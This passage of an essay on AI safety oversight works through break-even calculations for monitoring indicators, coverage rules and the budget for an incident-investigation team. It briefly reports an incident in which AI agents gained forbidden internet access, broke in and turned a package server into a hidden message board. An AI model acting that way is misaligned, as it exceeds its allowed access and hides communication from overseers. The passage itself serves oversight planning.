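When people dispute a probability, a monitor can calculate the range of priors at which an indicator would be worth its cost, then ask only whether the true probability is likely to fall within it. With a loss of 10,000, a safeguard indicator that costs 1 is worth buying at any prior between 0.038% and 0.84%. If it costs 5, the range narrows to between 0.088% and 0.65%. Advisers who can't agree on a number may still agree that it falls within the range. The method needs a named danger, a precaution and some idea of the error rates, so it can't help with a danger nobody has thought of.

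A minimum-coverage rule requires at least one working indicator for every serious danger on a list, whatever its estimated probability. It is easy to check, and it stops a funder from abandoning a danger because its probability is hard to estimate. But it also makes the funder pay for indicators whose readings would change no decision, and the funder may support a weak test just because it fills a gap. NASA's team avoided the first problem with its 140-metre target by calculating how much risk the target would remove before recommending it.

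Coverage rules can include some unlisted dangers if the list consists of safety assumptions instead of disasters. For example, OpenAI's tests assumed that the agents could not communicate or reach the internet. An alarm for each assumption would have covered the incident in which the agents turned a package server into a message board, even though few people would have predicted it.

Checking assumptions that nobody has written down requires general investigative capacity, meaning people with the time, skill and access to follow up anything odd. Three outside investigators studied the Hugging Face incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their inquiry covered events from 26 June to 13 July, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. An inquiry of that length would have fitted easily into the 46 days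 between the first forbidden internet access and the break-in, although these investigators already knew what had gone wrong.

A break-even calculation can set a rough budget for such a team. At the earlier assumed cost of $200,000 per person, five investigators would cost $1 million a year. If a serious incident would cost $200 million and the team would prevent a third of such incidents, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of an incident is above 1.5%. The one third is a guess, but a developer could test it by planting unfamiliar anomalies in its own systems and counting how many the team finds and how many it gets stopped.
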